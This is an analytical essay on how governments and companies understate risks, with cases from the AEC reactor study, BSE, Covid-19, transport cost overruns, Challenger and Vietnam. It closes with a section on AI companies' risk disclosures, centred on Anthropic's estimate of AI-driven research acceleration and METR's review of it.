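In 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, a study of the possible effects of a very bad accident at a nuclear power station. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the AEC polled experts, who put the chance of such an accident at roughly one in a million per reactor per year. The AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. Opponents of nuclear power seized on the study's account of the damage. Dixy Lee Ray, a later AEC chairman, called it an "albatross around our necks".

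In 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the AEC to update the study. The new damage estimates were even higher, because reactors had become larger and contained more radioactive material. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, reports that the highest estimate was 45,000 deaths.

The AEC also hired the Planning Research Corporation to estimate the probability of a major accident from the industry's short operating record. The company concluded that the rate was at most one per 500 years of reactor operation. For a fleet of 1,000 reactors, that would allow two major accidents a year.

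This figure was an upper limit rather than a prediction. If reactors have run for a total of *n* years without an accident, their record rules out (with 95% confidence) only accident rates above about 3/*n* a year. Showing from experience alone that the rate was below one in a million a year would have taken about three million years of accident-free operation. The AEC therefore could not use the record to support its experts' figure, which was 2,000 times lower than the company's limit. That gap was at least as wide as the one between engineers' and managers' estimates before the Challenger space shuttle disaster.

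The AEC did not publish the update when it was finished in 1965. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, says the agency feared more opposition to new reactors. This motive is plausible because the American Nuclear Society, which represents nuclear professionals, also says that refuting the 1957 study had become a priority, and it calls the committee's request for an update "a major mistake".

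The AEC had already given the public an estimate of the damage. When it learned that this estimate was too low for the new reactors, it concealed the finding and left the public with an outdated estimate.

An official could reply that a worst-case death toll means little without a probability. If every major accident killed 45,000 people, the expected toll would be 0.045 deaths per reactor per year at the experts' estimate of one in a million, and 90 at the company's estimate of one in 500. Both tolls are too high, because most major accidents would kill far fewer people. A range this wide is little help in deciding whether to build a reactor, but it accurately reflected how little the AEC knew. The agency could have published it with the same admission of ignorance it had made in 1957.

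According to WISE, the Union of Concerned Scientists obtained the update in 1973 through a Freedom of Information request. For the eight years before that, people took part in decisions about new reactors without knowing what the government's own scientists thought an accident could do. No American reactor has had an accident on anything like the scale the update described, so the concealment did not lead to deaths of that kind.

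### BSE and the sincere reassurer

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) is a fatal brain disease of cattle that British vets identified in 1986. People can catch a human form of it, called variant CJD, by eating infected tissue. The Independent reported that the first person to die of variant CJD was Stephen Churchill, in May 1995, aged 19. A judge, Lord Phillips, led a two-and-a-half-year inquiry into the government's response and published his report in October 2000.

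Phillips found that ministers believed the risk to people was remote, but they still introduced measures to keep potentially infectious parts of cattle out of food in case BSE could kill people. The grounds for concern grew after 1990, when BSE spread to other animals, according to The Caterer's *Conservatives misjudged risks of BSE*.

Phillips criticised officials for covering up BSE in the six months after its discovery. He said they then stopped concealing information but failed to give the public "a balanced picture about risk". They repeatedly said that beef was safe, without always explaining that its safety depended on the measures they had taken. *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2003) notes that two successive chief medical officers wrongly gave the impression that eating beef carried no risk. As health secretary, Stephen Dorrell said there was "no conceivable risk from beef",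 a statement he later admitted was a mistake, according to BBC News' *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000).

On 20 March 1996, the government contradicted its earlier reassurance by announcing that BSE had probably infected people. The Health Foundation says the reassurance left the public feeling betrayed. In *Statement by the Rt Hon Nick Brown at the BSE Inquiry Report* (2000), Brown, then agriculture minister, repeated the inquiry's verdict to Parliament: "The Government did not lie to the public about BSE", but the "campaign of reassurance was a mistake".

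BSE is a hard case for the definition of a misstatement. Ministers said that beef was safe and believed it, but they left out of their public account the remote chance, included in their internal estimate, that it could kill people. Even a remote risk can be material if it could kill many people. If ministers had estimated a 1 in 100 chance that BSE would kill 10,000 people, they could have said sincerely that they expected no deaths, but a parent who heard those odds might well have stopped buying beefburgers.

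The government's own precautions are the best evidence that the difference was material. If the danger to human life justified new rules on which parts of a cow people could eat, it is hard to argue that it was too small to mention to the public. So although ministers did not lie, they understated the risk by concealing their doubts.

The word "safe" made the problem worse because experts can use it to mean that a risk is low enough to accept, while many shoppers take it to mean no risk at all. Dorrell's phrase removed the ambiguity by denying any risk. This was plainly false, since the government had conceived of the risk and regulated against it, but it was probably an exaggeration by a minister who trusted his advisers.

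The Daily Telegraph (2000) defended the ministers in an editorial. It questioned whether they should have said that a link with the human disease was very unlikely but that scientific opinion differed. It argued that a government that did this about everything would spend all its time warning people about the risks of daily life. This is a good objection to publicising every remote danger, but it doesn't work well for BSE, because ministers were already talking constantly about the safety of beef and needed to add only a sentence.

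Accounts of the motive differ but are compatible. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* mentions protecting beef exports as well as preventing consumer panic. The Irish Times' *Avoiding a health scare led on to a national tragedy* reports the inquiry's finding that officials did not mean to protect farmers at the expense of consumers, but heard only what they wanted to hear from their experts. Officials who believed beef was safe would have seen no conflict between reassuring shoppers and helping farmers, which gave them a reason not to examine that belief too closely.

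By October 2000, 77 people had died of variant CJD. Many of them probably ate infected beef before anyone knew of the danger, and Phillips credited the government's precautions with protecting millions of people, as The Daily Telegraph reported. But the inquiry found that officials had failed to tell the people enforcing those precautions that human lives might depend on them. An inspector who thinks a rule deals only with a cattle disease may enforce it less strictly. If that happened, the campaign to reassure the public weakened the measures meant to make beef safe.

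### Covid-19 on tape

On 7 February 2020, President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in a recorded phone call that the new coronavirus spread through the air and was "more deadly than even your strenuous flus". But he also said he thought China's president would have the virus "in good shape", according to the transcript published by Rev (2020).

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reports that in February 2020 Trump was telling the public that the coronavirus was no worse than seasonal flu and would soon disappear. Later that month he tweeted that it was "very much under control in the USA", and The Fiscal Times quotes him predicting that the number of American cases would be "close to zero" within days. On 19 March he told the journalist Bob Woodward, "I wanted to always play it down", and said that he still liked to, "because I don't want to create a panic".

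Some of Trump's public statements were forecasts, and he may have believed them. His comparison with flu is harder to excuse, because he had said the opposite in private. It is more likely to have been a lie than anything officials said about fallout, reactors or BSE. Historians usually have to infer what a leader believed from the memos he received, but they have recordings of Trump describing the danger and explaining why he hid it.

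The recordings became public in September 2020, when news organisations reported on Woodward's book *Rage*. This was seven months after the first call and two months before a presidential election, a much shorter delay than in the fallout case. Even so, DW's *Trump on COVID-19* (2020) notes that Woodward was criticised for withholding the information for so long. The White House press secretary, Kayleigh McEnany, denied that the president had ever played the virus down and said he had "never lied to the American public about COVID", Good Morning America reports.

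By then the virus had killed nearly 190,000 Americans, according to WHYY's *Trump admitted to playing down the coronavirus’s severity, per new book*. Many people would have died whatever Trump had said in February, but if infections double every three days, taking precautions a week later means about five times as many infections. Nobody knows how many people would have acted sooner if Trump had told them what he told Woodward.

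### Do people panic?

Trump's defence depends on the premises that frank warnings cause panic and that panic does more harm than ignorance. If both are true, officials may be justified in understating the risk.

Sociologists who study disasters have found little support for the first premise. Clarke (2002) reviews about fifty years of their research in *Panic* and concludes that people rarely panic, even when terrified. E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, told him that nearly 700 field studies had found only "a very few marginal instances" of anything that could be called panic. American researchers who studied bombed German and Japanese cities after the Second World War found terror and anguish but little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the firestorm in Tokyo.

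This evidence has limits. Clarke acknowledges that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so there is no proper statistic for how rare panic is. His examples are also mostly fires, crashes and bombings, in which people can see the danger and help whoever is next to them. British ministers were worried about a different kind of overreaction. If millions of shoppers heard that beef might be infectious and stopped buying it, they could ruin farmers over a risk that turned out to be tiny. Research on how crowds escape from fires is little help in predicting this reaction.

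Officials have also described sensible reactions as panic. The committee on radiation experiments found that officials worried that the public would misunderstand the information and overreact, but also that people would understand it correctly and stop supporting the programme.

The AEC's records show concern about both public panic and public opposition. According to ACHRE, an AEC medical adviser proposed in 1947 that research should be unclassified only if, among other conditions, it would not cause "mass hysteria" or claims against the agency. In May 1953 Eugene Zuckert, an AEC commissioner, said that the agency had a "serious psychological problem" because one more incident could end testing in the United States. An AEC staff officer predicted that radiation burns in a nearby town would lead to an "immediate public clamor" to close the site. But people who demanded that the government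 stop dropping radioactive dust on their town would have been disagreeing with the AEC about whether the tests were worth it, not panicking.

Clarke and Chess (2008) argue in *Elites and Panic* that elites can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves, drawing on their research into the 2001 anthrax attacks. *Scrap the Myth of Panic*, from The Scholar's Stage, describes this "elite panic" as a fearful distrust of the public that leads officials to restrict information. Disasters make elite panic worse because leaders lose control of the events by which the public will judge them.

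The AEC monitor who avoided the dairies in St George fits this description well, since he gave up information he needed for fear of how people would react. But Clarke and Chess call their own argument "evocative, not definitive", and it is hard to test because a leader who hides a danger out of fear of the public looks much the same from outside as one who hides it to protect his career. Officials also vary a good deal. Paul Foster, a senior AEC official, argued in 1954 that citizens "must be made to look at the stark facts of life" about fallout, and Eisenhower approved publication.

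### When a warning costs too much

Some warnings do cause expensive overreactions. The Telegraph's editorial cited salmonella in British eggs. In December 1988 Edwina Currie, a junior health minister, said most of the country's egg production was affected. Egg sales collapsed, and she resigned two weeks later. Clarke also accepts that people sometimes overreact, as when some Americans mistook powdered milk for anthrax in 2001.

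People can also be afraid of the wrong thing. A 1953 Gallup poll indicated that 29 million Americans thought nuclear tests were affecting the weather. The AEC received about 1,000 letters from the public during and after that spring's tests, nearly all about the weather. So the agency had some reason to doubt that people would interpret information about radiation correctly. But secrecy may well have added to the confusion, because people who knew little about fallout had no way to tell that contaminated milk was a more serious worry than tornadoes.

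The second premise, that panic does more harm than ignorance, is therefore true in some cases and false in others. Suppose a frank warning about beef would cost farmers £1 billion, and would save 1,000 lives if the disease infects people. If the chance of that is 20%, the warning saves 200 lives on average, at £5 million each. If the chance is 1%, it saves ten lives on average, at £100 million each, and the government could save far more people by spending the same money on hospitals. An official who sincerely thinks a risk is remote can make a reasonable case for saying little about it.

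This calculation assumes that the official has the probability roughly right, which is unlikely if the official listens only to welcome advice. It also assumes that silence avoids the damage a warning would do, when it may only postpone it. Years of reassurance did not protect British beef exports, which the European Union banned a week after the announcement of March 1996.

Ignorance can also kill people directly. In 1977 a fire at a nightclub in Kentucky killed 165 people. Customers lined up calmly at the side exits, and some began to scream and push only when smoke and flames entered the room. Clarke thinks more of them would have escaped if they had felt urgency sooner.

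### Does that justify softening the truth?

Even when a blunt warning would do more harm than good, officials don't have to play down the danger. They can say how likely the harm is, what the government is doing about it and what people can do to protect themselves. Currie's remark about egg production gave people no idea how likely a single egg was to make them ill. McEnany said that Trump had wanted to express calm, but he could have told the public calmly that the virus was deadlier than flu.

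One episode in Nevada suggests that people respond well to practical advice. After a test in April 1953, AEC monitors set up roadblocks, checked nearly 400 vehicles for fallout and had about 50 washed. One monitor reported that the drivers "merely wanted to know what to do and how to go about it". The monitors had told them that the danger was not great, so the episode doesn't show how people would have taken worse news.

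The defence that reassurance prevents panic is weakest when people could have reduced the danger themselves. Parents in Utah could have stopped buying fresh milk, and Americans could have avoided crowds in February 2020. The defence looks stronger for the reactor study, because people living near a planned reactor could do almost nothing to make it safer. They could still have opposed building it, though, which the AEC seems to have feared.

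Softening the truth for the public can also mislead officials, who need to know how bad an accident is to decide whether to evacuate people. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the company's representatives did not tell even government officials how serious it was. Clarke quotes their explanation that they were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern".

False reassurance also makes people less likely to believe later statements. Clarke cites the US Army's programme to destroy its chemical weapons. The Army had said that no chemicals could escape, and when mustard gas and sarin leaked, it told nearby residents that they were in no danger. Researchers at the University of Arizona found that many people did not trust the Army's promises, and Clarke fears that they might not believe it in a real emergency.

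## Telling deceit from optimism and filtered reports

When an official estimate of a risk turns out far too low, the leader who announced it may have deceived the public. But the people who made the estimate may have been sincerely too optimistic, or the organisation may have filtered out junior staff's warnings before they reached the leader. British ministers believed beef was safe when they said so, and Trump probably didn't believe his own claim that Covid-19 was no worse than flu, but the public could not easily tell who was sincere.

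| | Deceit | Optimism bias | Filtered reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | The leader's papers contain a worse figure than the public one | Internal and public figures agree, and both are too low | Junior staff's papers contain a worse figure than the leader's |
| Direction of errors | Too low when a low figure helps to win approval | Too low whether or not anyone gains | Towards whatever superiors want to hear |
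| Learning over time | Little, because the errors are useful | Some, if forecasters see how their forecasts turned out | Little at the top, because reports of past failures get filtered too |
| Harsher penalties for misleading the public | Errors shrink | Little change | Little change, or larger errors if staff fear blame |

These explanations often combine, and bad luck is another possible cause. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), about a Canadian hydroelectric dam, lists "bad luck or error" alongside optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation as causes of overruns. But luck should make some projects cheaper than expected, so it seems a poor explanation for why nearly all estimates in a long run are too low.

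### A study of 258 transport projects

The best-known evidence that officials deliberately understate costs comes from railways, bridges and roads. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the estimated and actual construction costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries, completed between 1927 and 1998. They used the estimates available at the time of the decision to build and adjusted for inflation.

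| Type of project | Number | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% |
| Roads | 167 | 20% |
| All | 258 | 28% |

Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the researchers found no sign that estimates had improved over 70 years. Their sample was not random, because they used every project with good enough records. But they argue that overruns are probably larger in general than in their sample, since managers of the worst projects have the most reason to withhold cost records.

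"Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?" concludes, mostly by elimination, that strategic misrepresentation, which it equates with lying, best explains the underestimates. Honest technical errors should produce overestimates as well as underestimates, and should shrink as methods improve. Optimism might mislead someone forecasting a first or second project, but the paper finds it implausible that a whole profession would go 70 years without learning. That leaves incentives, since engineers and construction firms earn money if a project goes ahead, American cities compete for limited federal grants, and forecasters rarely suffer much for being too optimistic.

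The paper's only direct evidence of intent comes from the planning scholar Martin Wachs, who interviewed people involved in American public transport projects. Planners, engineers and economists told him they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's costs and raised its passenger numbers for a local politician who wanted it built. Some forecasters said they kept estimates low to give officials a reason to cut costs and save public money. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that this is more likely to waste money, because a project that looks too cheap can beat a better one.

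These interviews are better evidence of deceit than the statistics are, but they covered few projects, and Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also say they have not provided "final proof" of lying, a caveat missing from the paper's abstract. The lack of improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they knew the year of the decision for only 111 projects, and the overruns varied so much that they could easily have missed a modest improvement.

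The Channel Tunnel shows how hard it is to tell deceit from optimism in a single case. In 1987 its owner, Eurotunnel, told investors that 10% "would be a reasonable allowance" for unforeseen costs, but the tunnel cost about twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this deception because the estimate assumed that everything would go to plan, which almost never happens on a project of that size. But the directors may have believed the estimate. An internal forecast with a much larger allowance would point to deceit, and one with the same 10% would point to optimism.

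### Does a bigger project count as an overrun?

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, reject the methods and conclusions of the 2002 study. They call "error or lie" a false dichotomy that doesn't fit how governments procure large infrastructure in practice. Projects change as they develop. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) summarises Love's view that optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation cannot explain overruns on their own. The critics would measure overruns from the contract price instead of from the decision to build.

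The starting point can greatly change the size of a measured cost overrun. Suppose a council approves a tram line at 100 million. Residents ask for safer crossings, which add 20 million, and the council signs a contract for 120 million. The finished line costs 126 million. The overrun is 26% measured from the decision to build, but 5% measured from the contract.

Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, agree that the contract price is the right baseline for judging contractors. But they want to know whether the people who approved a project had accurate information, and an estimate made after the decision could not have informed it. They add that governments often commit to a project well before formally approving it, and that overruns measured from that earlier point are usually even larger.

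They are right about the starting point if the question is what the public knew when it could still say no. But that doesn't explain why the estimate was low. If nobody had thought of the crossings, the first figure was an honest estimate for a simpler tram line. If planners left them out because 120 million would have lost the vote, they understated the cost. The 2002 study mentions "salami tactics", a popular name for introducing costs one slice at a time. An early draft of the plans that included the crossings would be good evidence that planners left them out deliberately.

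The rest of the dispute was bad-tempered and less useful. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui said that a representative sample would have needed 383 projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that a poll of Iceland needs as many respondents as a poll of the United States. They added that the 2002 study had included a warning that its sample was probably unrepresentative. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui replied in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (2019) that their opponents' data and conclusions rested on "methodological artifacts". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues complained in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era* (2019) that the critics had left 13 of 14 alleged statistical errors unanswered.

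Flyvbjerg has softened his own position. In 2002 he and his co-authors rejected optimism as a primary cause of low estimates. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) lists optimism bias and overconfidence alongside strategic misrepresentation, and describes scope changes as a step between these biases and the final overrun. This is a large concession on whether officials lie, because an official who sincerely believes a low estimate is not lying.

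### Honest estimates can still come out low

A more serious problem for the 2002 argument is that honest forecasters can also produce estimates that are nearly all too low, because governments don't choose projects at random.

Suppose two bridges would each cost 100. Engineers estimate the costs honestly but imprecisely, so each estimate is equally likely to be 80 or 120. The government builds the bridge that looks cheaper. In three of the four possible pairs of estimates, at least one estimate is 80. The chosen bridge's estimate is therefore 80 three times out of four and 120 otherwise, which averages 90. The bridge will still cost 100, so the government should expect an overrun even though every engineer was honest. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be someone who overestimated what the prize was worth.

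With three bridges and slightly larger errors, the example comes close to the real data. If each estimate is equally likely to be 75 or 125, the cheapest-looking bridge has an estimate of 75 seven times out of eight. Its cost then exceeds the estimate 88% of the time, compared with 86% in the transport study, and the average overrun is 27%, compared with 28%. The example's numbers were chosen to fit, so the match isn't evidence that the winner's curse caused the real overruns. But because honest forecasters could produce similar results, we can't tell whether the real forecasters were dishonest from those two figures alone.

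Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved a general version of this result. If forecasts have any influence on which projects go ahead, the chosen projects will on average do worse than forecast, even if the forecasts for all the candidates are unbiased.

They also simulated the choice among 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as the true values, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of around 30%, the chosen projects cost about 15% more than estimated, and when it was around 50%, they cost about 30% more. A stricter standard for approval widened the gap between estimates and results, because a project was then more likely to need a favorable error to be approved.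 The chosen projects were still better than average.

Eliasson and Fosgerau say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception. The difference between road and rail estimates doesn't settle whether the cause is deceit or the winner's curse. In 2002 Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested that road estimates might be better because American states receive most of their road money by formula, while large rail projects more often have to win a vote. This fits deceit, since a railway's sponsors gain more from a low estimate, but it fits the winner's curse equally well, since stiffer competition makes the curse worse.

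The winner's curse is a better excuse for the engineers than for the minister. If she knows that chosen projects have run 28% over budget for decades, her best guess should be well above the winning estimate. Forecasters can correct for this by starting from the results of past projects. If she announces the winning estimate without a warning, she has misstated the cost, even though nobody gave her a dishonest number.

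### The Challenger estimates

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed. All seven people on board died. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

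Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 22%. If the risk was 1 in 100,000 per flight, as managers claimed, that chance was 1 in 4,000. The accident is therefore strong evidence that the managers were wrong, but it is no evidence about whether they believed their estimate.

NASA officials also had good evidence of the risk before the accident. A safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fair estimate for mature designs. The officials objected that those rockets carried no crew. They argued that the shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried one.

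A gap this large can arise without anyone telling a large lie. If a warning passes through five levels of management and each makes the risk sound four times smaller, 1 in 100 becomes about 1 in 100,000. Feynman didn't describe this exact chain, but he found that standards had slipped in small steps. The designers of the booster rockets had not expected hot gas to erode the seals at all. When gas eroded a seal a third of the way to the depth at which one had failed in a test, officials said they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to finding a crack a third of the way through a bridge's beam under its expected load, which would mean the design had already failed.

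The engines had a similar history. American aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only blades that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. A manager who read only that conclusion would have been reassured.

Engineers also disagreed among themselves about the risk of main engine failure. Those at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300, while those at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000. An independent consultant thought it was 1 or 2 in 100, and NASA's managers said 1 in 100,000. This suggests that people's stake in the engine, as well as their rank, affected their estimates.

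Feynman offered two explanations without choosing between them. The managers may have promised near-perfect safety to keep government funding, or they may have sincerely believed their figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers. Private notes in which a manager used the engineers' figure would favour the first explanation.

Feynman was much more impressed by how NASA tested the shuttle's software. An independent group examined each program as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious. He saw no sign that people in this work were gradually fooling themselves. The software staff faced pressure to launch from the same agency, so how they looked for and reported faults probably made a difference.

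### Deceivers who deceive themselves

Leaders can also come to believe what they tell the public, which makes deceit hard to separate from optimism. In an essay on the Pentagon Papers in The New York Review of Books in November 1971, the philosopher Hannah Arendt retold a medieval story about a sentry who sounded a false alarm as a joke. He then ran to the walls himself to defend the town against the enemy he had invented. Arendt concluded that the more people a liar convinces, the more likely he is to end up believing his own lies.

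Arendt thought that liars usually come to believe their own lies by convincing others, but that the order was reversed in Vietnam: "The deceivers started with self-deception." Officials never fully convinced the public, so they could not have gotten the belief from their audience. They were so sure they could win people over that they ignored the evidence, including evidence that they were failing to do so.

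Filtering can't fully explain this, because accurate reports did reach senior officials. In 1964 the CIA told Johnson that if Laos and South Vietnam fell to communism, probably no other country in the region would quickly follow, except perhaps Cambodia. Officials who did not literally believe the domino theory still used it in their planning. Reports from the field were less reliable, because the officers who wrote them knew their superiors would judge them by the results. Arendt repeats Ellsberg's story of an American commander who told his adviser, "Son, you're writing our own report card in this country," after the adviser kept reporting that the Viet Cong were still present in local hamlets.

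Dated documents can test Arendt's argument that officials deceived themselves first. If she is right, their private estimates should already have been too hopeful when they spoke to the public. The records of July 1965 fit this badly, at least for troop numbers, because McNamara's memo gave Johnson much worse figures than Johnson announced a week later. Arendt's account works better for beliefs about whether the strategy would succeed. Her best example is Walt Rostow, an adviser to Johnson who treated as fact another writer's guess that North Vietnam's leader might give up the war to protect his factories. North Vietnam had too little industry for a threat to its factories to work.

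### Why organisations repeat their mistakes

The 2002 transport study assumed that honest forecasters would have learned from 70 years of overruns. Ellsberg's experience in government gives a reason to doubt that assumption. In *Some Lessons from Failure in Vietnam* (1969), his remarks at a 1968 conference, he complained that American officials persisted in "denying and disguising our failures" and called for research into how governments and armies learn.

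By 2008 Ellsberg was calling the problem an "anti-learning mechanism". He argued that organisations avoid studying their disasters because a study would show who was to blame, and might leak. People avoid putting awkward facts in writing for the same reason. Nobody wants the organisation to perform badly, but the penalties for being found at fault outweigh the benefits of understanding what went wrong.

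Ellsberg's main example is the Pentagon Papers. The Nixon administration inherited the study, but Ellsberg says that none of its officials admitted to reading it. In 1970 he urged Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, to read it. According to Arendt, the White House and the State Department could not even find their copies. McNamara's decision to commission the study is a counterexample to Ellsberg's claim, since McNamara was one of the people it was likely to embarrass, but officials' later neglect of the study supports the claim.

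If Ellsberg is right, an organisation can honestly repeat the same error for decades because nobody has looked into it. A lack of incriminating documents is also weaker evidence of a leader's innocence, because staff may have avoided writing any. Penalties become harder to design too. In 2002 Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested financial, professional or even criminal penalties for consistent or foreseeable errors in estimates. These might deter deceit, but they would also give organisations another reason not to find out how wrong their estimates had been.

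### Which evidence separates the explanations

From most to least useful, the evidence is:

1. What the leader said or read in private at the time. A memo or recording with a worse figure than the public one is the best evidence of deceit, as with Trump's calls to Woodward. A private figure that matches the public one points to optimism or filtering.
2. Successive drafts of the estimate. A figure that was low from the start suggests optimism, and one that improves a little at each level of management suggests filtering. If it fell because a politician wanted it lower, as in the case of Wachs's planner, someone deceived the public.
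3. What the leader prepared for. A government that quietly orders supplies for a long war doesn't expect a short one. A lack of preparation, as before the occupation of Iraq, is weaker evidence of sincerity.
4. Whether estimates change when incentives do. If forecasts improve as soon as forecasters have to pay for overruns, the earlier errors were probably deliberate, although the forecasters may just have started taking more care.
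5. A long record of errors in the same direction. This is a good reason to expect higher costs than officials announce, but a poor guide to why, because both the winner's curse and a failure to study past mistakes can produce it without any dishonesty.

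## What AI companies disclose about their own risks

Historians can check what Johnson or NASA's managers told the public against internal records that later came out, but the equivalent records at AI companies are mostly still private. The leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, usually learn about their own accidents first, and can measure how much AI is speeding up their research. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) shows how much such private information can matter in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors). Someone who looks only at the models Anthropic has released could think that their abilities jumped once and then improved at the old pace, but the unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look much more likely.

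### Reasons to reassure and reasons to alarm

Companies have several reasons to sound reassuring. Customers want safe products, regulators are less likely to step in if existing precautions seem to work, and investors pay less for a company whose next product might be delayed. These pressures were unusually strong in autumn 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing what could be the largest share offering ever, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

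AI companies can also benefit from warning about the risks of their models. A company that calls its model dangerously powerful tells investors that the model is powerful. The company may find it easier to recruit researchers who worry about the danger, and lawmakers may consult it when they write the rules.

The Associated Press analysis *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 27 September 2026) examined these motives. The heads of both companies had recently warned that their best models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the agency that the companies seemed to want public favour and a hand in setting their own safety rules, just before the midterm elections and the companies' share listings. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk drew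 attention away from present dangers, such as the use of AI in war.

Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. OpenAI's reply is stronger, because a pause delays a company's work and costs it much more money than a speech. Anthropic's reply is a fair answer to the charge that it discovered the danger just before selling shares, though a company can also call for regulation for years because it wants influence over the rules.

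Some critics say the companies are inventing the danger. President Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a hoax, and the presidential adviser David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Even if the companies have a motive to exaggerate, the critics would still need to show that the warnings go beyond the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked at Anthropic's internal data and largely confirmed one warning, that AI is speeding up AI research. Nobody has a comparable measurement for the warning that AI could escape human control.

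A company can act on both sets of motives at once by warning about the technology while reassuring the public about its own products. In August Anthropic rated the most serious risks from its models as low. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that companies should improve their models more slowly, to give safety work time to catch up. These positions are consistent if the danger comes mainly from future models. They would also suit a company that wanted to sell its current models and influence how future ones are regulated.

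Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI companies and government needed to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. He thought AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. This forecast doesn't show that other executives misled anyone, since they may have sincerely expected fewer job losses. The accusation holds only against those who privately expected something similar. Anthropic also sells software that would do some of this work, so a cynic could read the forecast as an advertisement.

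Anthropic has also volunteered much that a company seeking only to reassure the public would have kept quiet. In June 2026 it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and warned that this path could eventually leave humans unable to control AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Leaders at several companies later signed a statement, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced, asking the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A slower pace might protect the leading companies, but it would also limit what they could build.

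### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects improvement in its models' capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

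In August Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which runs to 186 pages. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE noted that Anthropic also admitted it was less confident about this than before.

METR read a private version of the report. The report's central estimate of the acceleration was just under a factor of two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

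The public statement that the speed-up was "less than two" matched the central estimate of 1.97, so it was not a lie. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is about eleven days of progress a year at the old pace, which is too small for anyone to measure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, and this is right, because someone who hears "less than two" can't tell 1.2 from 1.97. At least one well-informed outsider did guess low. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, though that forecast may predate the report.

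Anthropic therefore understated the acceleration, but only mildly. The omission mattered because it bore on whether the company had crossed its own threshold. The closest parallel is with the British ministers who sincerely called beef safe but did not mention their remaining doubts. An honest editor could have written the same sentence by summarising an estimate of just under two as "not yet".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. It disagreed about the threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly already crossed. Anthropic did not immediately comment to the Associated Press. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and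 that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

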